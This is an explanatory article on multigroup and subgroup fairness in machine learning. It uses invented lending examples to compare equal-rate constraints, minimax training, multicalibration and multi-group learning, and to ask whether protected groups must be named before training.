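# Multigroup and subgroup fairness in machine learning: why protected groups need not be fixed before training

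## Groups, errors and guarantees: the basic ideas

Multigroup fairness, also known as subgroup fairness, is an area of machine learning that studies how well one predictive model serves many overlapping groups of people. Banks and courts use predictive models to estimate who will repay a loan or commit another offence, and a model that is accurate on average can still perform badly for some of the people it scores. Most fairness methods start from a short list of protected groups, typically races and sexes, and train the model to make some statistic nearly equal across them. Multigroup methods cover far larger collections of groups, and some can add a group that nobody had thought of until the model was in use. A central question in the field is whether a developer must name the groups that need protection before training the model.

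A model can treat every group on a short list equally and still treat a combination of those groups unfairly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that gives a positive decision to black men and white women and to nobody else. If the decision is a loan and there are 100 applicants of each combination of race and sex, half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex get one. Separate checks by race and by sex therefore show no disparity, even though no black woman gets a loan. Adding combinations to the list soon makes it unmanageable. If an application form has twenty yes-or-no entries, and a group may require, exclude or ignore each of them, there are about 3.5 billion groups.

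Developers also often do not know which groups to name. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from engineers at Meta, gives this as one reason industry has made little use of multicalibration, one of the main multigroup guarantees. Some groups appear only later. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) mentions a face recognition system that its maker tests in good light and a customer then uses in worse conditions.

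### Models, losses and groups

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The input x records an applicant's income, debts, occupation and so on, and the outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. A model is a function f that turns x into a prediction f(x). The prediction may be a decision (1 to approve, 0 to refuse) or a score between 0 and 1 that the lender reads as the chance of repayment. Training selects one model from a model class, the set of functions the training procedure can choose from. For example, a class might contain every formula that multiplies each entry in x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

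The class of models matters because it may contain no model that works well for every group. If heavy debt is a warning sign among salaried applicants but reflects ordinary investment among self-employed ones, any single weight on debt will be wrong for at least one group.

A loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a number between 0 and 1, given the true outcome. The simplest assigns 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a right one, so the average loss, L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], is the error rate. A real lender would assign a larger loss to a default than to a lost customer, which changes the best cut-off but not the reasoning below.

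A group, in the notation of Globus-Harris and colleagues, is any rule g that takes an input and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The rule need not match a category in law or in ordinary speech. Each group has a weight μ, the share of the population for which g(x) = 1, and the model has a loss within the group:

L(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1].

Suppose the lender's model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 past applicants, an error rate of 10%. It made 36 errors among the 300 applicants under thirty (12%) and 34 among the 200 who were self-employed (17%). Among the 60 applicants who were both under thirty and self-employed, it made 24 errors (40%). This group has weight 0.06, so it contributes 0.06 × 0.40 = 2.4 points to the overall 10%. Halving its errors would lower the overall rate only to 8.8%, a change that a developer watching the average could easily overlook. The lender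 also can't solve the problem by training a separate model for each group. Okoroafor (2026) notes in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* that this approach fails when groups overlap, since a self-employed applicant under thirty would receive two predictions.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

A second set of invented counts illustrates the statistics that fairness methods most often compare. The lender has 100 homeowners and 100 renters as applicants. From the information it has, it scores each applicant's chance of repaying as either 0.9 or 0.4, and it approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The counts include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender rarely learns.

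| | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 80, of whom 72 repay | 40, of whom 36 repay |
| Scored 0.4 | 20, of whom 8 repay | 60, of whom 24 repay |
| Selection rate | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All errors | 16 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group, and this lender is far from meeting it.

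The false positive rate is the share of people with a true outcome of 0 whom the lender approves. Of the twenty homeowners who would default, the lender approves eight, so their false positive rate is 40%. The false negative rate is the share, among people who would repay, whom the lender refuses. If a model predicts default instead of repayment, the two names are swapped, which causes much confusion in discussions of lending.

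Scores are calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the cases scored p have the outcome. The scores here are calibrated for both groups. Of the homeowners scored 0.9, 72 of 80 repay, and of the renters scored 0.9, 36 of 40 repay, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% repayment rate in either group.

Calibration within groups is useful, but it is a weak guarantee. Suppose the lender ignored its detailed information and gave every applicant their group's average score, 0.8 for homeowners and 0.6 for renters. These scores are calibrated too, because 80 of 100 homeowners and 60 of 100 renters repay. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.7 or more, it refuses every renter, including the forty with a 0.9 chance of repaying. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give the example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If black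 and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. They compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighbourhood.

### The model that no rival beats on any group

The coarse scores fail because they waste information. At the other extreme stands the Bayes-optimal model, written f*, which for every input x makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss among all cases that share that input. For a lender who counts both kinds of error equally, it approves exactly those applicants whose chance of repaying, given everything on the form, is above one half. This model is the best possible one for every group at once, and the proof takes three lines:

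1. At each input x, by definition, f* has an expected loss no higher than that of any other model h.
2. The loss of a model within a group g is the average of its expected losses over the inputs with g(x) = 1.
3. If f* is no worse than h at every input, it is no worse on average over any set of inputs, so L(f*, g) ≤ L(h, g).

The converse also holds. If a model f is not Bayes-optimal, there is some set of inputs, with positive weight, on which a different prediction has lower expected loss. Let g pick out that set and let h be f*. Then h has lower expected loss than f on g. Globus-Harris and colleagues combine the two directions: a model is Bayes-optimal if and only if no other model has lower loss on any group. So if a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, someone can in principle find a group on which another model would do better.

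The second line of the proof requires g to be a function of the inputs. If group membership cannot be determined from the lender's form, the Bayes-optimal model for that form need not be the best model for the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example using data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which does not use sex as an input. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%, so a model that used sex could be more accurate for women. More generally, the optimal model for the whole population is also optimal for a group when membership adds no information about the outcome beyond the inputs (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

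Optimality is also relative to what the inputs contain. A Bayes-optimal model that sees only postcodes is still a crude model.

### What a finite sample can show

Nobody can compute f* exactly, because the lender has a limited number of past cases and most combinations of entries on the form occur once or never. The lender fits the model to training data, a set of cases with known outcomes, and hopes that the patterns carry over to new applicants, though some will not. A sufficiently flexible model can memorise the training cases, including chance patterns, and then do much worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. The usual safeguard is a holdout set, a set of labelled cases used only to test the model.

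Claims about groups can overfit too. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong, which anyone can define after the fact. In the lender's records, that group is a list of 100 applicants with an error rate of 100%. The list is useless for recognising future applicants and would pick out almost no one in a holdout set. Guarantees therefore either limit how complicated the rules defining groups can be or require fresh data to confirm that a group is badly served.

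A holdout set becomes less reliable with reuse. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes machine learning competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and submit again. The hidden data give a fair estimate only for a model that does not depend on them, and the model depends on them once a team has adjusted it in response to a score. Scores can then keep rising while true performance does not improve. Anyone who tests one group after another against the same holdout set runs the same risk.

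Even without any searching, error estimates for small groups are uncertain. If a model's true error rate in a group is 20%, the rate measured in a random sample of 10,000 members will usually be within 0.8 percentage points of that, and in a sample of 100, within about eight points. The lender's 24 errors among 60 young self-employed applicants are compatible with a true rate of roughly 28% to 52%, and even the low end is well above the overall error rate of 10%.

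A group of ten people is often too small to show whether a model treats its members unfairly. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how far decisions about a group must differ from the overall rate before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, at the customary 5% level. If a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to show a significant disadvantage; if it refuses half, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90%, no group of fewer than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even when the lender refuses every member. They call this a resolution limit, and on standard research datasets they reach it after combining only two attributes. Small groups also make corrections unreliable because, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues, adjusting a model on a handful of observations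 can itself overfit.

For this reason, multigroup guarantees usually loosen as groups get smaller. In Globus-Harris and colleagues' version, a model's loss on a group may exceed that of the best comparison model by ε/μ, where ε is a small tolerance fixed in advance and μ is the group's share of the population. Okoroafor uses the same scaling in a current statement of multi-group learning, which asks one model to compete with the best model for each group. With ε = 0.01, the allowance is two percentage points for half the population and almost 17 for the young self-employed. Some allowance is unavoidable with finite data, but it means a small group can be treated very badly without violating the guarantee. Ferrara and colleagues stress this problem when they discuss a similar weighting by group size in the work of Kearns and colleagues.

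### Equal across groups, or as good as possible within each

In the table of homeowners and renters, the lender's decisions are Bayes-optimal for the information it has, so no other lender using the same information could get the renters' error rate below 28%. But the lender refuses 40% of the renters who would repay and only 10% of the homeowners who would. A renter who is refused but would have repaid has a real grievance, and some researchers argue that a duty to equalise error rates would push lenders to collect better information about the groups that fare worst.

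This lender can equalise selection rates with the fewest extra errors by approving forty more renters from those with a 0.4 chance of repaying. Sixteen repay and 24 default, with the fees and damaged credit that follow, and the renters' error rate rises from 28% to 36%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such results are typical, since a single cut-off produces different error rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. In the Broward County data, with 25% as the assumed best cut-off for detaining a defendant, equal false positive rates for black and white defendants require cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so neither group gets the best cut-off. They also show that making the scores of black defendants less accurate lowers that group's false positive rate, which matches the rate for white defendants when those scores are barely better than random.

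Pfohl and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that models that do as well as possible for every group do not generally perform equally well across groups. A developer therefore has to choose between equal performance and the best performance for each group, and that choice largely determines whether the groups must be named in advance. If the goal is equal performance, each group's result is tied to the others, so adding a group can change what the model must achieve for the groups already listed. If the goal is the best achievable accuracy within each group, there is no such conflict, because one model, f*, achieves it for every group that the inputs can describe, including groups that nobody has named yet. This holds only as long as the developer is free to move towards f*. Within a fixed model class, a gain for one group can still be a loss for another, for example when the model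 must use the same weight on debt for salaried and self-employed applicants.

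## Training under constraints for a fixed list of groups

Developers who want equal performance across groups usually build that requirement into training. They choose a model class H, list the groups and pick a statistic such as the selection rate. They then look for the most accurate model in H whose statistic comes out nearly the same in every listed group. This is constrained training. If R(f) is the rate for the whole population and R(f, g) the rate within group g, the problem is:

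minimise L(f) over all f in H, subject to |R(f, g) − R(f)| ≤ c for every listed group g.

The tolerance c sets how much inequality the developer will accept. When the constraint applies to selection rates and c = 0, it is statistical parity. Equalised odds, another common choice, constrains both false positive rates and false negative rates.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gave a general method for training classifiers under fairness constraints, and the first large-scale subgroup methods were based on it. The method handles any statistic that averages over a set of people fixed independently of the model, such as all renters or all renters who would repay. It does not handle calibration, which is measured over the people to whom the model gave a certain score, because that set changes when the model changes.

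Agarwal and colleagues connect statistical parity to the four-fifths rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender in the earlier table would fail a similar rule for housing status, because it approves 40% of renters and 80% of homeowners, so the renters' rate is only half the homeowners' rate.

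### Putting a price on violations

Ordinary training software minimises error and has no means of obeying side conditions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore turn the conditions into charges. They split each constraint in two, one half for a group's rate being too high and the other for its being too low, and give each half a price λ of zero or more. Error and charges then form a single sum:

J(f, λ) = L(f) + Σ λₖ (vₖ(f) − c),

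where vₖ(f) is the gap that constraint k limits. The sum defines a game between two procedures. A learner chooses f to make J small, and a price-setter chooses the prices to make J large, up to some maximum total. The price-setter gains by raising the price of any violated constraint. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice, the learner has the lowest error that the constraints allow, apart from a small slack that shrinks as the maximum price grows.

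In the lender's case, sixty of the renters each have a 0.4 chance of repaying. Approving one of them is a mistake 60% of the time and refusing one is a mistake 40% of the time, so each approval adds 0.2 errors on average. To equalise selection rates, the price-setter offers a bonus for every renter approved and an equal charge for every homeowner approved. While the bonus is below 0.2, the learner refuses all sixty, the selection rates stay at 40% for renters and 80% for homeowners, and the bonus rises. Once it passes 0.2, the learner approves all sixty, the renters' rate jumps to 100%, and the bonus falls again.

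The solution is the average over many rounds, not the model from any single round. On average, the learner approves these sixty renters about two-thirds of the time, which brings the renters' selection rate to 80%. The method therefore returns a randomised classifier, which draws one of the models from past rounds each time it makes a decision. Randomising can achieve better combinations of accuracy and equality than any single model in H can, but two renters with identical forms may get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users will prefer a single model, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the constraint.

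In each round, the learner only has to solve a standard problem, classification with a different penalty for each mistake. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. The procedure uses group membership during training but does not need it when the model makes decisions, which matters to a lender who is not allowed to ask applicants their race.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, holding back a quarter of each dataset for testing. Almost every method they compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative loss was on Dutch census data, used to predict who has a prestigious occupation. Most of the tests compared only two groups, and none compared more than four.

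### Where the trade-off comes from

Constrained training can reduce accuracy far more than those results suggest. Suppose that 70% of people belong to group A and 30% to group B. The only input to the models in H is x, which is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half. The outcome always equals x in group A and 1 − x in group B.

| Rule | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
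| Predict x | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Predict 1 − x | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Always predict 1 (or always 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predict x for A and 1 − x for B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best model that uses only x predicts x. It is wrong about 30% of people, all of them in group B. At any value of x, a prediction that is right for A is wrong for B, so the two groups' error rates always add to 100%. Equal error rates must therefore be 50% each, even if the model randomises its predictions. The constraint raises overall error from 30% to 50%.

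The rule in the last row makes no errors, so the two groups' interests do not inherently conflict. The conflict comes from the model class, which contains no rule that makes different predictions for the two groups when x is 1. Predicting x is the Bayes-optimal rule using only x, but it is wrong for everyone in B because x does not determine who belongs to B.

Adding membership to the inputs does not always remove the trade-off. Suppose H contains only linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of x and membership with a cut-off. There are four kinds of person here (A or B, with x equal to 0 or 1), and a linear rule can be right about any three of them but not all four. The most accurate linear rule is wrong about half of B and nobody in A, for an overall error of 15%. Under an equal-error constraint, the best a developer can do is mix two linear rules, which gives an error of 25% on each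 group. The trade-off is smaller than before, but it disappears only when H also contains rules that let the effect of x depend on membership.

Adding a constraint can never lower the minimum error. Any model that satisfies eleven constraints also satisfies the first ten, so the eleventh can only remove candidates, and the best model in a smaller set is never better than the best in the larger one. The minimum stays the same if at least one model that achieves it also meets the new constraint, and rises otherwise. Enlarging the model class H can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but constrained training keeps H fixed as the list of groups grows.

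Sometimes the law limits which models a developer can use. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on attributes such as race or sex, and that lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. If A and B were men and women, a lender could not lawfully use the error-free rule. If they were salaried and self-employed applicants, the obstacle would more likely be the developer's choice of model.

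### From a short list to a rich class of groups

A short list also allows what Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. Their example is the model from the previous section that approves only black men and white women. It approves 50% of each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% of each combination. If outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, a check of false positive rates misses the disparity too. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training penalty applies only to gaps between listed groups, and a learner that shifts its errors onto an unlisted combination incurs no penalty for doing so.

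Listing every combination is no remedy once there are many attributes, because the method of Agarwal and colleagues has to keep a price for every constraint. Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a group class G, such as every group that some linear rule over the protected attributes can pick out. They ask for the most accurate randomised model subject to

α(g) × |FP(f) − FP(f, g)| ≤ γ for every g in G.

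Here FP(f) is the overall false positive rate, FP(f, g) is the rate within group g, and α(g) is the share of all cases that belong to g and have a true outcome of 0. A γ of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points for a group with an α of 10%, and up to four points for one with an α of 50%.

An Auditor replaces the player that sets the penalties. In each round, it searches G for the group with the largest weighted gap under the Learner's models so far and places the whole penalty on that group. The Learner then trains a new model that balances error against the penalties for all the groups found so far. Neither player has to list every group in G. G may even be infinite, because its groups can divide a finite dataset in only finitely many ways. The Auditor's search is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice both players use fast approximations based on linear regression.

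Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game reaches an approximate solution in a reasonable number of rounds. Their experiments used a simpler version, fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. Each round is faster, but the method is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

They ran it on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive is a lower-crime community labeled high-crime. They treated 18 features as protected, including the racial make-up of the population and police force, and average income by race. Always predicting "lower crime" gives an error of 30%. The game produced models ranging from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness that the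 Auditor could find. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group with an α of 10%.

A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested whether constraints on single attributes would also protect combinations of attributes, making the Learner-Auditor game unnecessary. On three of four datasets, single-attribute constraints left considerably more subgroup unfairness than the game did. On the fourth, a law school dataset with four protected attributes, they did almost as well. The gap was large on the Adult income data, which had three protected attributes, so a small number of attributes does not explain the law school result.

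Subgroup fairness also increased error by different amounts across datasets. On Communities and Crime, the game cut unfairness from 0.026 to under 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. On a small dataset of student grades, it removed the measured unfairness and raised error by about two percentage points. Single-attribute constraints raised error by more than three points on that dataset and still left some unfairness.

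The Auditor is approximate, so it might miss groups and make a model look fairer than it is. To check, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes in the Communities and Crime dataset to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured 400 groups directly. Before any correction, 61% of the groups had an unfairness above 0.02, and communities with many white and few black residents had the higher false positive rates. By the seventh round the disparity had reversed and fell on mostly black communities, so anyone who stopped then could have deployed a model with the opposite bias to the original. By the thirteenth round it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds no group's unfairness exceeded 0.0028.

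These results have two weaknesses. First, on the Adult data the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, and the error of the resulting models showed no clear relationship to the chosen γ. Second, all the figures come from the training data, so with fewer than 2,000 communities and a very large group class, some of the measured fairness may not carry over to new cases.

The method covers many more groups, but the developer still chooses both G and H before training. In the main experiment, G contained linear rules over 18 features, so a group defined by one of the other 104 features had no protection of its own. To include such a group, the developer would have to enlarge G and train again. The new solution could have a higher overall error and change the rates for groups whose constraints were already met. The methods described later update a deployed model without fully retraining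 it. Kearns and colleagues suggest that a richer H might reduce the trade-off, which is consistent with the A and B example, but they did not test this.

More recent constrained methods still select groups in advance. Many combinations of attributes contain too few people to measure, so *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) constrains only those with enough data. It also constrains every single-attribute group, because ignoring small combinations could otherwise leave a visible gap between, say, men and women. One auxiliary model checks all the selected groups at once, which keeps the computation manageable. The error bound grows with the square root of (log|W|) / n, where |W| is the number of selected groups and n is the size of the smallest group or of its complement, whichever is less. Going from a hundred groups to ten thousand makes the bound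 about 1.4 times looser, while reducing n to a hundredth of its size makes it ten times looser.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Equal error rates have an odd property: a developer can achieve them by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. Minimax training avoids this by asking for the model whose worst group error is as low as possible:

minimise, over f in H, the largest of L(f, g₁), …, L(f, g_K).

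*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) solves this with another game. A regulator gives each group a weight, and a learner minimises the weighted error. After each round, the regulator raises the weights of high-error groups more than those of other groups. The final model chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. Groups may overlap, and the model does not need group membership as an input.

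No group has a higher error under the minimax model than under any equal-error model from the same class. If a model gives every group an error of e, its worst group error is also e. The minimax model has the lowest worst group error in the class, so none of its group errors can exceed e.

The difference can be large. Diana and colleagues trained a minimax model and an equal-error model on the COMPAS reoffending data, with groups for race and for sex. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. The equal-error model's ranged from 38% to 39%, so requiring equal errors raised the error even for the group with the highest error under the minimax model. On Seoul bicycle-hire data, with the seasons as groups, the equal-error model matched the minimax model in spring and summer but had higher error in autumn and winter. Like the subgroup experiments, these comparisons used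 the training data.

Minimax training doesn't require equal performance, but it keeps the fixed list of groups and the fixed model class, so it still has to trade one group's performance against another's and can't always give each group the best performance. In the A and B example, the two errors add up to 100%, so the lowest possible worst error is 50%, the same as under the equality constraint. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that adding groups to a minimax guarantee makes the loss of overall accuracy more severe.

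The minimax target can also be too lax. If outcomes in one group are as random as coin flips, every model has a 50% error there, and any model with an error of 50% or less on the remaining groups counts as optimal. Diana and colleagues offer a second version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. The cap can also apply to false positive rates. The plain minimax problem is trivial for these rates because a model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% raised overall error to 39%, and reducing it to zero raised the error to 44%.

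Minimax training may change nothing when models are very flexible. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for fairness methods, describes cases where minimax solutions are indistinguishable from those of ordinary error minimisation. This must happen when a model fits its training data perfectly, because every group's training error is then zero and reweighting the groups has no effect. Any difference in error between groups then appears only on new data.

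### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Economists have studied the same choice by plotting the error of one group against the error of another. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) define the fairness-accuracy frontier as the set of achievable error pairs for which no other achievable pair has lower error for both groups and a smaller gap between them. The frontier contains the best pair for a designer who cares only about total error, only about the worse-off group's error, or only about the gap.

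Its shape depends on a property of the inputs. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group's best model has a lower error on that group than on the other, and group-skewed otherwise. A designer of this kind who cares enough about the gap can justify raising both groups' errors to narrow it if the inputs are skewed, but no such designer can if they are balanced.

The A and B example is balanced. Moving from the most accurate model to the equal one takes 50 points from A and gives 50 to B, but more people lose than gain because A is larger. The homeowner and renter example is skewed because the lender's information predicts homeowners' repayments better. With that information, the lowest possible error rates are 16% for homeowners and 28% for renters. Equalizing them would add twelve mistakes per hundred homeowners without helping any renter. Liang and colleagues suggest that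 skew may arise when records are more accurate for one group, such as richer patients. Of two widely used healthcare datasets, they found one skewed and one borderline.

They also consider a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else chooses the model. If the permitted inputs are group-balanced, banning group membership as an input makes every designer worse off by the criteria that define the frontier. Groups A and B are an extreme case, since allowing membership as an input removes all the errors in both groups.

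A frontier drawn from complete knowledge shows what is possible, but developers have only samples. Fallah and colleagues study one linear model that serves two groups, with the designer weighting one group's error by λ and the other's by 1 − λ. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, setting λ to 0.9 for the larger group reproduces overall error, while setting it to 0.5 counts the two groups equally. The paper proves that training on limited data changes the two groups' errors unevenly. One group's error can rise while the other's falls, even when the weighted loss rises only slightly, so the trained model may reflect different weights from those the designer chose.

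They propose planning data collection around the frontier. If the same characteristics predict default in both groups, a lender should gather more repayment records from the group that carries more weight and whose outcomes are noisier. If the predictors differ markedly between groups, and the lender has no other source of information on its applicants' characteristics, it should collect similar numbers of records from each group, whatever the weights.

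### When equal rates are the right target

Equality constraints suit cases where the goal is to compare groups. An employer subject to the four-fifths rule has to compare selection rates, and a model that is as accurate as possible for every group may still fail that test. The lender's approvals of homeowners and renters are an example. In such cases the law provides a short list of groups, so the main advantage of multigroup methods matters less.

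Constraints can also help when the records are wrong. Suppose homeowners and renters repay equally often, but a faulty system has logged many renters' repayments as defaults. A model that fits those records well will refuse too many renters, and a search for groups with high error will miss this because it relies on the same records. Requiring equal selection rates reduces the error. Globus-Harris and colleagues cite results showing that when training data is biased in certain ways, fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy on representative data and can improve it. The argument depends on knowing that the groups really are alike in the statistic the developer equalises. If renters do default more often, the same constraint produces the extra defaults calculated in the previous section.

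In a third case, the law or the setting requires everyone to share a single model. If no permitted rule serves both groups well, someone must decide how to divide the errors, and a constraint or a set of weights at least makes that decision explicit. Equal error is still a poor default here. Diana and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse and is used mostly on disadvantaged families. Raising the error rate for one group of children to match another's would protect nobody, and a cap on the worst group's error avoids that harm.

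## Choosing what to guarantee for every group

Constrained training compares groups with one another. A developer can instead compare a model's predictions for a group to that group's own outcomes, or compare the model's error on the group to the lowest error other models reach on it. The first comparison leads to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, and the second leads to multi-group learning. All three extend to large classes of groups more easily than equal rates do.

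### Four guarantees

The lender's 100 homeowners, 80% of whom repay, and 100 renters, 60% of whom repay, can illustrate each guarantee. Suppose the form shows whether applicants have a record of paying bills on time, and that those with such a record have a 0.9 chance of repaying while the others have a 0.4 chance.

Equal rates extend the constraint of the previous section, on a statistic R such as the selection rate, to every group in the class:

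|R(f, g) − R(f)| ≤ c for every g in G.

Approving everyone with a good record fails this test for selection rates, because it approves 80% of homeowners and 40% of renters. Approving a random 80% of each group passes, and it also equalises both error rates, because approval no longer depends on anything about the applicant. But the lender would then be wrong about 32 homeowners and 44 renters on average, instead of 16 and 28.

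Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in each group to match the average outcome:

|E[y − f(x) | g(x) = 1]| ≤ ε for every g in G.

A score of 0.7 for everyone matches the overall repayment rate but fails, because it is 0.1 too low for homeowners and 0.1 too high for renters. If the lender instead scores homeowners correctly but gives 0.3 to renters with good records and 0.8 to other renters, the average score for renters is 0.6, which is correct. These scores pass if G contains only homeowners and renters, even though they rank the renters in the wrong order.

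Multicalibration applies the same test at every score:

|E[y − p | f(x) = p, g(x) = 1]| ≤ ε for every score p and every g in G.

The backwards scores fail, since only 40% of the renters scored 0.8 repay. The true chances, 0.9 and 0.4, pass. The earlier score of 0.6 for every renter also passes if G contains only homeowners and renters, but it fails once G includes renters with good records, because 90% of them repay. For this reason, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, requires calibration on every sufficiently large group that some family of simple rules can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes.

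Multi-group learning compares the model with rivals from a class H:

L(f, g) ≤ min L(h, g) + ε for every g in G, where the minimum is over all h in H.

A lender who refuses every renter is wrong about the 60 who would repay. That policy does not meet the guarantee if H contains the rule that approves anyone with a good record, which is wrong about only 28 renters. Rothblum and Yona (2021) stated the general form of the guarantee in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*. The best rule in H may differ from group to group, so the developer will often need a model from outside H, as Tosh and Hsu (2021) point out in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. In the earlier example of groups A and B, only the rule that treats the two groups differently meets the guarantee, while the equal-error and minimax solutions miss it by 50 points in each group.

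| Guarantee | What each group gets | Does the Bayes-optimal model satisfy it? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | The same selection or error rate as the population | Not in general | Legal tests that compare a few groups |
| Multiaccuracy | Predictions that are right on average | Yes | Forecasts of group totals |
| Multicalibration | Scores that mean what they say | Yes | Prices, and scores that people read as probabilities |
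| Multi-group learning | Error close to that of the best rival | Yes | Decisions with one agreed loss |

### Why three of the guarantees need not cost accuracy

None of these guarantees rules out the most accurate model, which predicts p*(x), the true chance that y = 1 given the inputs x. Among the members of a group for whom p*(x) = p, a fraction p have the outcome on average, so p* is multicalibrated for any groups that the inputs can describe. Averaging over the scores shows that it is also multiaccurate. Decisions based on p* have the lowest possible loss in every group, as shown earlier, so they also satisfy multi-group learning.

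Equal rates often do rule it out, as the lender's selection rates showed. Rothblum and Yona warn that as the class of groups grows, the only models with equal rates may be trivial ones or ones deliberately made less accurate for some groups.

Nobody can learn p* exactly, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that much simpler models can satisfy these guarantees. Suppose that a circuit of size s can decide who belongs to each group, and that every group contains at least a share γ of the population. Then some circuit of size proportional to s/(ε⁴γ) is multicalibrated to within ε. The bound depends neither on the number of groups nor on how complicated p* is, though halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. They also showed that a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated without increasing its average squared distance from p*, although the resulting model is somewhat more complex.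 If the model has to stay within a fixed class, the trade-offs of constrained training apply again.

Whether multi-group learning is achievable also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose the lender wants to minimise the average of the false positive and false negative rates in every group. In a group where a fraction b repay, approving someone with a repayment chance r adds to the false positive rate in proportion to (1 − r)/(1 − b), and refusing them adds to the false negative rate in proportion to r/b. Approval is better exactly when r is greater than b. If 80% of homeowners repay and 60% of an age group repay, the lender should refuse an applicant with a 0.7 chance as a homeowner but approve the same applicant as a member of the age group, and no model can do both. Rothblum and Yona show that, under a mild condition, the guarantee is achievable for all groups and rivals only if the best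 prediction for a person depends on that person's inputs and chance of the outcome alone.

### From calibrated scores to good decisions

Calibration within a group does not by itself produce low error there, as the score of 0.6 for every renter shows. Multicalibration leads to multi-group learning when the group class also divides each group by the rival models' decisions. Suppose that, within a group g, the scores of f are calibrated both on the people a rival h would approve and on those it would refuse. Suppose also that f gives some of the people h would approve a score p below one half, and so refuses them. A fraction p of them repay, so refusing them is right more often than approving them. The same reasoning applies to people whom f approves and h would refuse. Thus f does at least as well as h where the two disagree, and L(f, g) ≤ L(h, g).

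Multiaccuracy on the same sets is not enough, because errors at different scores can cancel out. Tosh and Hsu examine an earlier result that uses multiaccuracy to bound a group's error. The bound is about four times the error of the best rival model, so it is no better than guessing once that rival is wrong one time in eight. Tosh and Hsu also construct a model that passes a multiaccuracy test based on its rival but makes twice as many errors as the rival does.

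The weaker guarantee is cheaper, however. According to Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, the number of training cases needed for multiaccuracy grows with 1/ε², while multicalibration needs a considerably higher power of 1/ε. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the cost of multicalibration also grows exponentially with their number. They propose intermediate guarantees, the simplest of which adds a test that multiplies each error by the score:

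E[g(x) f(x) (y − f(x))] ≈ 0 for every g in G.

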